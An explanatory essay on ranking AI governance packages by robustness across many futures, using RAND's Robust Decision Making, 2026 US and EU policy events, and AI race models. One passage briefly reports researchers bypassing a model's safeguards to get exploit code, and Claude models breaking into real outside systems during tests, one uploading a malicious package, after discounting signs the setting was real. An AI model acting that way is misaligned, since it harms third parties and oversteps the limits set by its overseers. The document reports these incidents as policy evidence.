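# Ranking AI governance packages by the share of futures in which they work

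## What robustness ranking is and what question it answers

Robustness ranking compares policies when nobody can confidently predict the conditions in which they will operate. Analysts describe many possible futures, often hundreds or thousands, use a computer model to estimate how each policy would do in each future, and rank the policies by the share of futures in which they succeed. The best-known version is Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Its users include water agencies and climate researchers. It could also compare packages of rules for artificial intelligence. A package might combine compute reporting (a duty to tell a government about AI training that uses more than a stated amount of computation), licensing (a requirement to get permission before training, using or releasing certain models) and staged release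 (opening a model to widening groups of users, with checks between stages).

Scoring a package by the share of futures in which it does well enough can mislead, because the score doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Suppose one package passes in 94% of the tested futures and another in 50%. If the first package's few failures are catastrophic and the second's many failures are narrow, a government could reasonably prefer the second, depending on how likely it thinks the catastrophes are and whether anyone can repair the first package before they happen.

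### Deep uncertainty

Analysts use robustness ranking under deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines this as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely its possible futures are, or how to value the outcomes.

The words "cannot agree" matter as much as "do not know". Two officials may read the same evidence on AI licensing and still disagree about whether strict rules would drive developers abroad. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from long records, but no such record exists for AI licensing. An analyst who picks a probability anyway has taken a side, and anyone who holds the other view can reject every conclusion that depends on it.

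### How it differs from forecasting and from scenario planning

The textbook way to choose under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. The analyst gives each future *j* a probability *p(j)*, scores package *i* in that future with a utility *u(i, j)*, and picks the package with the largest sum of *p(j)* × *u(i, j)* over all futures. The analyst may consider a great many futures, but this is still one forecast because it uses a single set of probabilities.

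*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this "predict-then-act" and describes two ways it goes wrong. The parties may argue over the projections and never get to the solutions. Or they may accept the projections and choose the plan that best suits them, only for the plan to fail when the future turns out differently. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that relying on predictions can also undermine trust in the experts who make them. RDM's developers do not reject expected utility, and they grant that analysts should look for the optimal policy in the ordinary way when the risks are well defined.

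Scenario planning is the older alternative. A group writes a few contrasting stories about the future and asks how a plan would fare in each. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) note in *Tough enough?* that Peter Schwartz, one of the best-known practitioners of scenario planning, recommends just two or three stories. The stories carry no probabilities, which helps people take an unwelcome future seriously without conceding that it is likely. But three stories cover few of the possible futures, and somebody has to choose them. Lempert, Popper and Bankes cite psychological research in which people favour stories about one dramatic event over stories of gradual change, so a workshop may overlook problems that build slowly. They also complain that scenario planning offers no systematic way to compare policies.

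Robust decision making (RDM) considers many possible futures, as scenario planning does, and uses the calculations of risk analysis. Analysts start with a proposed plan and look for the futures in which it fails, rather than first settling the probabilities and then deriving the best plan. The parties can then ask what they would have to believe about the world to drop that plan for another. They can often agree on the answer even if they will never agree on a forecast.

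### The basic terms

A *future* is one complete set of values for the uncertain parameters, such as how fast the cost of training a model falls and how many developers evade a rule. Each future is one test case, and the whole collection is the *ensemble*. Writers in this field use *scenario* loosely, sometimes for a single future and sometimes for a future paired with a policy. The term is most useful for a group of futures that share a few stated conditions, such as those in which a given policy fails.

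A *threshold* is the level of loss or performance that separates acceptable from unacceptable, and the *pass fraction* is the share of futures in the ensemble in which a package meets the threshold. For example, in RAND's work for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, the agency counted its 2005 plan as failing in any future where the total cost was at least 20% above the best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of 200 futures, so its pass fraction was roughly 40%.

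The 40% would be a probability only if the 200 futures were equally likely, which nobody had claimed. Adding fifty dry futures to the ensemble would lower the plan's pass fraction, even though California's climate had not changed.

A package's *regret* in a given future is how much worse it does than the best available package would do there. If a package leads to losses of 30 where the best alternative would have led to losses of 20, its regret is 10. In a future so bad that every package misses the threshold, the best one still fails but has zero regret.

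### Where the method came from and how it proceeds

RDM grew out of an argument about what imperfect models are good for. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged the institute's combat modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations were meant to provide insight. Robert Lempert tells this story in his chapter of *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019), edited by Marchau, Walker and colleagues. He thinks the sceptics asked for the wrong thing, because a model that could not forecast the fighting might still have helped the British decide which forces to send.

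Lempert and Popper recall that in the early 1990s they were struggling separately with climate change and the transition of eastern Europe's communist economies, while their colleague Steve Bankes, a computer scientist, was working on how to use flawed models. In RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), Bankes distinguished two uses of a model. The first combines what people know into a stand-in for the real system and uses it to predict. The second, exploratory modelling, treats each run as an experiment that shows what would follow if certain guesses were true. Ten years later, the three men's book combined exploratory modelling with a search for robust policies, which do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. The book recommended using ensembles of hundreds to millions of cases. It also recommended adaptive policies, which change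 in response to new information, because a fixed plan seldom suits very different futures.

An analysis now runs in a loop.

1. **Structure the decision.** The parties list their goals, the measures they could adopt and the uncertainties outside their control, and the analysts choose or build a model that connects them.
2. **Generate cases.** The computer runs every package through every future. The product is a large table of results.
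3. **Find vulnerabilities.** A statistical search, called scenario discovery, picks out the few conditions that best describe the futures in which a package fails. For the Californian water plan, three of six uncertain factors mattered, and only in combination: less rain, less of it soaking into the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water.
4. **Weigh trade-offs.** The parties compare the packages inside and outside those scenarios, often by plotting how each one does as the scenario becomes more likely.
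5. **Repeat.** Somebody proposes a better package, or a future nobody had considered, and the work starts again.

People propose packages, and the computer does most of the testing. Lempert's chapter assigns the computer to find counter-examples that its users would rather not see, which is sensible because people are good at inventing plans but rather bad at looking for reasons to abandon them. The process repeats until the parties settle on a package, and no formula determines when they should.

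### Carbon taxes, subsidies and 1,611 futures

An early application follows most of these steps. In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments that tax carbon emissions should also subsidise clean technology. In standard economics, the tax alone is better unless the market fails in some further way, because a subsidy would otherwise distort it. Such failures can arise because a technology may get cheaper as more people use it, and buyers may learn from earlier buyers whether it works. Early adopters then benefit everybody else without being paid for it.

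No one knew how strong these effects were, so Robalino and Lempert built a model economy whose members differ in their tastes and their caution and choose among high-, medium- and low-emitting sources of energy. The model had more than 40 parameters, and many combinations of values gave absurd results. A search algorithm looked for combinations that reproduced the energy market and emissions of the mid-1990s, and in which no technology grew from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years. It found 1,611 combinations, whose projections of annual carbon emissions over the next century ranged from 1 billion to more than 30 billion tonnes.

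Robalino and Lempert compared three strategies. The first was a tax that starts at $100 a ton and rises by 5% a year, but returns to its starting level if the world economy shrinks. The second was a 40% subsidy that ends once clean technology holds half the market, or if it has failed to reach a fifth after 15 years. The third combined the two. Testing the strategies in every dimension at once was impractical, so they used statistical analysis of the 1,611 combinations to identify four parameters that strongly affected the future market share of clean technology: how far its price falls with use, how quickly people learn from one another, how much their preferences vary and how strongly they dislike risk. They added the damage from climate change as a fifth parameter, laid a grid over the five and held the others at their average values. At each point on the grid, they scored the strategies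 by regret, measured in world economic output between 1995 and 2045.

The tax alone did best where people were much alike, learned little from each other, and prices hardly fell with use. The combination of tax and subsidy generally did best where differences between people, learning and price declines were more than negligible. A tax raises costs for everyone, including people who will not switch, while a subsidy encourages people already inclined to switch, whose purchases then lower the price and inform others. The combination also gained when people were either very risk-averse or hardly risk-averse at all, and the tax held up best in between. The subsidy alone was never a viable response to climate change.

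The next step was to work backward to how probable a policymaker would have to think these spillovers were to prefer the combination. The threshold was odds of about 1 to 2, or a probability of one in three. Policymakers can use that figure without accepting anybody's forecast, because they only have to judge whether their own probability is above or below it.

Last, the researchers searched some 5,000 further points, across the full range of the parameters, for places where their conclusion failed. They found that the tax alone also performed best where there was no learning, where there was only slight learning among people with identical preferences, and where energy costs had no effect on economic growth. Lempert's 2019 chapter, which retells the study with a fourth strategy of doing nothing, reports that this search found no plausible counter-examples. The original paper is more reliable.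 Two of its exceptions are close to conditions in which the tax was already known to perform best, so they hardly change the advice on climate policy, but the third is a separate condition that a finance ministry would want to know about.

### Framing a decision and making one

Robalino and Lempert based their recommendation on a map of conditions, and a ranking of strategies would have hidden most of that map. This fits how RDM's developers describe their method. In *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* (2006), Lempert, Groves and colleagues write that RDM reduces a complicated problem to a few key trade-offs for decision-makers to consider, and that it "does not determine the best strategy".

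In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2018), the philosopher Casey Helgeson describes decision theory as normally starting from a finished table, with the available actions in the rows, the possible states of the world in the columns and an outcome in every cell. The theory then gives a rule for choosing a row. Robust decision making (RDM) and related methods help people draw up the table by working out which states are worth telling apart and which actions to include. Helgeson suggests that the deeper the uncertainty, the more of the difficulty lies in drawing up the table.

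Helgeson also points out a drawback of that help. Scenario discovery starts from one plan and divides up the futures according to where *that* plan fails. If analysts began with a licensing package, they would get scenarios that matter for licensing, and might then judge staged release by those same scenarios. The usual reply is to repeat the exercise starting from other packages, which is fair if somebody has the time and money to do it.

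Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that framing a decision can be separated so cleanly from making it. The same researchers who decline to name a best strategy also recommend strategies that do acceptably well across many futures, and that is already a view about how to choose. Selecting information for a decision-maker also requires some idea of what a good decision is. Their doubt seems justified, and pass fractions show why. A minister who sees 94% printed above 50% will take the first package as the recommended one, whatever the analysts meant by the table. Mogensen and Thorstad also ask whether counting futures amounts to treating them as equally likely, which would bring back the probabilities the method was meant to avoid.

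## Defining the packages, the goals and the disputed parameters

Suppose two officials disagree about licensing. One thinks it would keep dangerous AI models away from the public, while the other thinks it would slow American companies and let Chinese ones catch up. Nobody can test either opinion as it stands, because each mixes a policy, a goal, a guess about the world and a theory of how they connect.

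To structure a decision, Lempert, Popper and Bankes sort such a mixture into *levers* (the measures a government could adopt), *outcomes* (the results people care about), *uncertain parameters* (disputed facts that the government cannot set) and *relations* (the rules, usually equations, that connect them). Here is the officials' quarrel after sorting:

| | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
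| Lever | Permission before release | Permission before release |
| Outcome | Harm to the public | Time lost by American developers |
| Uncertain parameter | How much of the harm arises only after release | How many months foreign rivals are behind |
| Relation | Fewer dangerous models in public hands means less harm | Each month of waiting brings rivals a month closer |

The officials now disagree about two numbers, and a computer can try many values of both. If one of the numbers turns out not to affect the choice, they can stop arguing about it.

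In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) recommends Robust Decision Making for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Mengesha also criticizes developers' safety policies for focusing on preventing harm and neglecting what to do when prevention fails. Compute reporting, licensing and staged release are mostly preventive too, so a fuller list of levers would include emergency plans.

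### Compute reporting

The compute threshold is the amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations, that triggers a report. For example, *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, as it stood in July 2026, set this threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and places it in a stricter class for models with systemic risk.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model qualifies or the developer learns that it will. A notice can therefore arrive before training ends. The developer may argue that its model is exceptionally harmless, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also put a model in the stricter class on its own initiative, even if the model is below the compute threshold. It can revise the threshold as hardware and algorithms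 improve.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it can request information, get access to a model for testing, order that a risk be reduced, impose fines, and request that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The largest fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission prefers to begin with technical talks. A European developer does not need permission to train or release a general-purpose model, but it can lose the right to sell one.

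California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025), uses a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers it covers, rather than to make them announce each training run. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and update it every year, report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state and protect whistleblowers (ZwillGen, 2025). The law includes civil penalties (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025) but no power to stop a release.

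New York's RAISE Act is similar. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written before either measure became law, describes both as applying only to large developers of frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties are due to begin on 1 January 2027. As signed, it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

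These laws combine several measures, which an analyst has to separate. The simplest package to test is a duty to report large training runs plus a power to ask questions about them. Recall can be treated as an additional measure, since a government that can withdraw a model will do much better in some futures than one that can only read about it. For the simplest package to work, dangerous models must require more computation than the reporting threshold, developers must count that computation honestly, and somebody in government must act on the report before the damage occurs.

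### Licensing

A licensing office can grant permission, refuse it or attach conditions. Neither the EU nor the United States has a statute that explicitly requires such permission for general-purpose models, though the United States has come close to requiring it without a statute.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a classified test of models' ability to carry out and defend against cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners". The public may get the model later than those partners do, so the common summary "30 days before release"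 is imprecise. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models it had already released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" requirement, which lets officials write confidentially to one company to say that it now needs a licence to export something. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

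Meanwhile OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 for 26 June. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners instead, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events together amount to licensing. Its description fits the facts, because a developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product will hesitate to refuse a voluntary request.

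The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, so analysts cannot test it as a package. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Its legal basis is also shaky. American export rules treat the release of certain technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. But someone who prompts Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). The Harvard Law Review essay compares this with cloud computing, which the Commerce Department has classed as a service outside the rules. The department could reply that access eventually gives away the technology, because foreign developers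 can train a rival on a model's answers (distillation). The essay answers this well by pointing out that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable form, yet the rules on foreign nationals still exclude that form.

Congress could remove some of the legal doubt about licensing by passing a law. A writer for Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme without plausible statutory backing. A statute might face challenges too. Vagle (2026) observes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it remains unclear whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment. An analyst of American licensing should therefore include some futures in which a court strikes it down.

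The fairest version to test is a statute that gives a public agency a fixed time to approve or refuse each model release and requires it to give reasons. It works if the agency can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one in that time, users cannot get the same capability elsewhere, and officials treat developers alike.

The Fable case is discouraging on the first two points. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and the same demonstration could be produced by every model the company tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the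 company is right, the government took away a useful product for nearly three weeks while the capability that worried it was still available in other models.

### Staged release

The stages of a release can differ in safeguards as well as audience. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

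Developers can do all this voluntarily. To make it a package, a government has to decide who chooses the first users, what the developer must check and who can stop the next stage. Under the June order, the government may help choose the trusted partners but has no power to forbid a wider release. A stricter version would require the developer to publish its checks and wait a minimum time between stages.

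The measure works only if dangers appear while few people have the model, the partners keep it secure, and the developer can withdraw it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that the developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, loses control on publication. Early stages can still help with such models, but the last one is irreversible.

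### Turning goals into thresholds

Every party can endorse the goal "keep the public safe", but a computer cannot check whether it is met until the parties choose a measurable outcome and set a threshold for it.

To set a threshold for harm, the parties could start with SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A package might then fail in any future where AI causes such an incident within ten years. For delay, the parties could use the 30-day period in the executive order and fail any package that holds up a typical new model for longer.

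Concentration of power is harder to measure because it can occur in two places. A few developers may dominate the market, perhaps because only large ones can afford the paperwork. Power may also become concentrated in the government. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democrats, and a president who holds back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

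The parties can test the market side with a number, such as the share of frontier computing power that the three largest developers control. On the government side, they could ask whether one official can block a model in secret and without court review. The answer depends mainly on how lawmakers wrote the package, so it will be the same in nearly every future, but it can still disqualify a package before the computer runs anything.

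Each goal has its own threshold because a single combined score would let success on one goal offset failure on another. Suppose a package loses one point for each day of delay and 40 points for giving the president secret control over releases. A licensing scheme that gives the president that control but saves 50 days would then score 10 points higher than a scheme that does neither. Some people would reject that trade however many days it saved, and others would deduct far fewer than 40 points, so whoever chose the number would decide the dispute for them. Separate thresholds also show which goal a package missed.

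Thresholds can exaggerate small differences, since a future with 49 deaths might pass while one with 51 fails. Analysts should therefore keep the underlying losses as well as the pass or fail results.

### Six disputed parameters

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a good source of parameters. The British government published it in June to help departments test their policies. It identifies six critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can use it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate. The office puts each on a scale from 1 to 5, where the ends mark plausible outcomes for 2030 rather than absolute limits, but gives no probabilities.

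It then describes five scenarios. For the original edition, the office started with 32 combinations of five uncertainties, each with two extremes. Its analysts reduced these to 13, and experts voted for a final five. Robust Decision Making would keep many more. Six five-point scales give 15,625 combinations, although some would be incoherent.

An analyst cannot simply copy the scales. The security scale runs from severe, widespread misuse and malfunction to milder, rarer cases. That is largely what AI rules are supposed to change, so an analyst who used the scale as an input would fix the amount of harm before testing any package. The office leaves out British policy to avoid this problem, but it keeps other countries' policies. In one story, allies agree on shared safety standards, which a British department can treat as outside its control but the European Commission or the White House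 cannot.

The six parameters below are narrower. Where nobody has measured a parameter, the range is a judgement.

| Parameter | Range to test | Package it breaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | 2029 to after 2050 | Licensing |
| Computation needed to train a dangerous model | 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations | Compute reporting |
| Share of harm that arises before public release | Almost none to half | Staged release |
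| Lag of open-weight and foreign rivals | 0 to 18 months | Licensing and staged release |
| Share of the most capable models whose developers comply | 50% to 100% | Compute reporting |
| Cost of delay | Two weeks to three months per model, at a slight to severe monthly cost | Licensing |

Licensing appears most often in the last column, but it is not necessarily the worst package, because a package that can fail in several ways may still rarely fail.

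**Speed of progress.** In the British office's fastest scenario, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in the same month (June 2026), gives much later dates. The institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 2047. Because these are medians, the range for this parameter should extend beyond 2050.

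Recent evidence supports giving substantial weight to rapid AI progress. The British office cites figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a doubling roughly every three months. Software suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers, but faster software work may also speed up AI research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the trend is more informative than the exact figure.

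At one doubling every three months, a 30-day review takes a third of the doubling time, which a licensing office could probably tolerate. A legislature that needed two years to amend the licensing tests would fall eight doublings behind. Fast progress therefore damages licensing most when the technical tests are set in statute.

**Computation needed for dangerous capability.** European and Californian lawmakers chose compute thresholds ten times apart, and neither figure is a measurement of where danger begins. One story in *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has the largest public models using well over 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026, which gives a possible upper end for the range. The lower end, 10²⁴, is a tenth of the European figure. It allows for better algorithms and for distillation, which lets a small model learn abilities from another developer's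 model. Anthropic's finding that its lighter models could reproduce the Fable 5 demonstration also suggests that some worrying abilities don't need the largest training runs.

If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations would drop below the European compute threshold in a little over two years, and compute reporting would then miss it. A threshold can also be too low, so that officials receive hundreds of reports on harmless models and overlook the dangerous one.

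**Harm before public release.** Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests.

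Not every such incident counts as harm before release, because developers also test models that are already on sale. Mythos 5 had been with trusted partners since 9 June, though never open to the general public. The harm came from the developer's own testing. Staged release does not address this because it limits only the number of customers, and a licence that applies only at release does not address it either. A licence for training or internal use might help, and so might California's reporting duty, which covers assessments of risk from a developer's internal use of its models. Nobody knows what share of future harm will arise this way, but an upper limit of one half is high enough to show whether a package depends on that share.

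**The lag of rivals.** This is how long it would take someone else to offer the same capability if a government restrained the leading developers. At one end of the British office's scale, open-weight models are about as good as closed ones, so the lag is near zero. At the other end, closed models are far ahead, which an analyst might translate into a lag of 18 months. In one of the Centre for Future Generations' stories, an open-weight developer matches a breakthrough after four months, which is an assumption but a reasonable middle value.

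The lag matters because it limits how much protection a hold can provide. If a package holds a model back for *s* months, and a rival would release an equivalent *L* months after the model's original launch date, the public gains the smaller of *s* and *L* in months of protection. A six-month hold provides four months of protection if the lag is four months, and none if there is no lag.

The parties also dispute why the lag has shortened. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that one unnamed American official described distillation as Washington's main explanation. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a government could lengthen the lag by making American models harder to copy, but it would have much less control over the lag if the other two are right.

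**Compliance.** The European Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed its code of practice and are implementing it. This is encouraging, but "most" is imprecise, and it is easier to verify that a developer has signed than that its training runs comply. Mengesha expects developers to resist rules that slow them down, because each developer bears the burden of its own compliance while everyone shares the benefit. The range of 50% to 100% covers both views.

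The compliance figure should count models rather than developers, and weight the most capable models heavily. If nine out of ten developers obey but the tenth has the most dangerous model, a compliance figure of 90% is very misleading. Evasion hurts compute reporting most, because a developer can keep a training run secret and its rivals may never find out, whereas an unlicensed public release is visible.

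**Losses from delay.** These depend on how long a package holds up a model and how much is lost each month. The summer of 2026 gives some idea of how long the delays might be. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in limited preview before the reported approval. The executive order allows up to 30 days of government access, and an earlier draft allowed 90. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, industry representatives had objected that a longer period would slow their releases. Two weeks to three months is therefore a fair range for the delay to each major model.

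The loss per month is much less certain. Customers who lose a new model can usually go back to an older one, so they lose only the difference between the two. In the British office's slowest scenario, AI adds little to the economy, and a month's wait would hardly matter. In its fastest, AI compresses decades of scientific breakthroughs into years, and a month's wait could leave patients without a medical treatment for a month longer.

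Delay can also increase harm. Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. If attackers already have a comparable open-weight model, a three-month licensing review leaves hospitals and banks exposed for three more months to software vulnerabilities that the delayed model could have found. An analyst should therefore let the length of the review affect both delay and harm.

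## Estimating how each package performs in each future

A table of three packages and a thousand futures has 3,000 cells, each holding an estimate of the harm and delay that one package would lead to in one future. No government has run these packages long enough to supply the figures from experience. Analysts can instead ask experts, write equations or use language models. Researchers have tried all three methods on AI policy, and each has weaknesses that could change a ranking.

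### Asking experts

*AI Preparedness* (2026), from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), relies on the judgement of seven CFG staff. CFG's stories also supplied some of the parameter ranges above. The staff began with more than forty ideas for European AI policy and judged each against five scenarios. In "Plateau", progress slows; in "Big AI", a few firms dominate; in "Arms Race", the United States and China compete at the expense of safety; in "Diplomacy", governments cooperate after an accident or convincing evidence of danger; and in "Takeoff", AI systems automate their own development.

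Each scorer rated every idea from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and noted the scenarios in which it would be especially valuable or might backfire. The scorers also recorded how confident they were in each idea and chose their top ten. CFG kept the twenty ideas that seemed to do well across the scenarios. It flagged an idea as potentially controversial, without disqualifying it, if three or more scorers saw serious downsides in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on which future came about.

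The scorers describe robustness in words. For instance, they rate a partnership with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India as essential in Arms Race, critical in Big AI, important in Diplomacy and valuable in Plateau, but of "moderate value in Takeoff where rapid acceleration outpaces diplomatic coordination". This judgement is sensible, and readers can dispute it because the scorers give a reason. But it is hard to compare with a threshold, because it is unclear whether "moderate value" is a pass or whether "critical" is better than "essential".

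The method also scales poorly. Forty ideas and five scenarios require 200 judgements from each scorer, which is feasible, but 3,000 would not be. Few people could say how licensing would do if rivals were four months behind and 80% of models complied, and then how that would change at six months and 75%. Experts are more useful for judging the direction of an effect and explaining the reasons for it.

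CFG concedes that its scoring does not capture how the options depend on one another. This is a serious gap, because CFG scored the options one at a time but recommends them as a system and warns governments against picking single items. For example, its proposed "CERN for AI", a public research institution, would need computing power from the special zones that another option would create. An analyst who scored AI rules one at a time could badly misjudge a package, since compute reporting may achieve little by itself but a great deal when combined with a power to recall models.

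A filter like CFG's also tends to remove the measures a government would want to add to a package that does well in most futures but fails disastrously in a few. CFG says it prefers robust, politically feasible measures to highly scenario-specific ones. An emergency power to halt AI training across a country would be useless in Plateau, but in Takeoff it might matter more than everything else on the list. Suppose it is worth 50 points in Takeoff and nothing elsewhere, while a broadly useful measure is worth 2 points in every scenario. The broad measure looks more robust, but the emergency power is the better choice for anyone who gives Takeoff more than a 4% chance.

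Licensing, compute reporting and staged release are not among the final twenty, though CFG does recommend promoting the European code of practice abroad and building tools to verify international agreements. Their absence is only weak evidence against them, because CFG was looking for ways to strengthen Europe's position more than ways to restrain developers.

### Modelling the race between developers

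A computer can use equations to fill thousands of cells in seconds. The best-developed equations for AI policy describe a race in which developers can go faster by neglecting safety.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and very simple model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. When *μ* is large, differences in capability matter more to the outcome than reductions in safety. The winning team's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

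Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is *ε* × *s* × *e*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

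*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

When *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If there are two teams and enmity (*e*) falls by half, both take full precautions and the risk disappears.

Surprisingly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two hostile teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival takes more risks to stay ahead. A confidential compute report to a regulator wouldn't show developers how close the race is, but a public register would, and in this model that could be worse than having no reports at all. Licensing could reduce the danger if the paperwork made some teams drop out, but the package might then miss its threshold for concentration of power.

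*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) extends the race over many rounds and adds a crude form of monitoring. The main version has two developers. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost and advances one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and advances *v* steps. Every round brings in some income, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize. An unsafe developer has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out all its earnings. It may also be found out in any round, and then it loses that round's income. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival. Developers tend to imitate whoever earns more, and the paper examines which behaviour becomes dominant.

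In a short race the prize dwarfs everything else, so the rest drops out of the algebra. Take what a safe developer earns against another safe developer as 1. Two unsafe developers earn *v*(1 − *p*) each, because they finish sooner but may lose everything. They would both do better by being safe if *v*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe one gets nothing and the unsafe one, which no longer has to share the prize, earns 2*v*(1 − *p*). Safe behaviour spreads if it earns more against an even mix of opponents. That requires 1 + 0 to exceed 2*v*(1 − *p*) + *v*(1 − *p*), or

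*p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

If unsafe developers are 50% faster, the two boundaries for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers behave safely to avoid a setback, so regulation adds nothing. Between 33% and 78%, developers would all be better off if everybody were safe, but competition makes them unsafe, so regulation helps. Below 33%, the gains from speed outweigh the setbacks, and Han and colleagues conclude that forcing developers to be safe would lower welfare.

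That last conclusion needs a large caveat, because "welfare" here means the average payoff to the developers. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the developers share the damage from a setback. This did not move the boundaries for short races, but it still left out the public. If the public also loses nine times as much as the developer in each setback, the lower boundary becomes (1 − 1/*v*)/10, or about 3%, and the region where regulation does harm almost disappears. Counting users' gains from faster AI would push the boundary back up. The region where regulation harms people therefore depends mostly on whose gains and losses the analyst includes.

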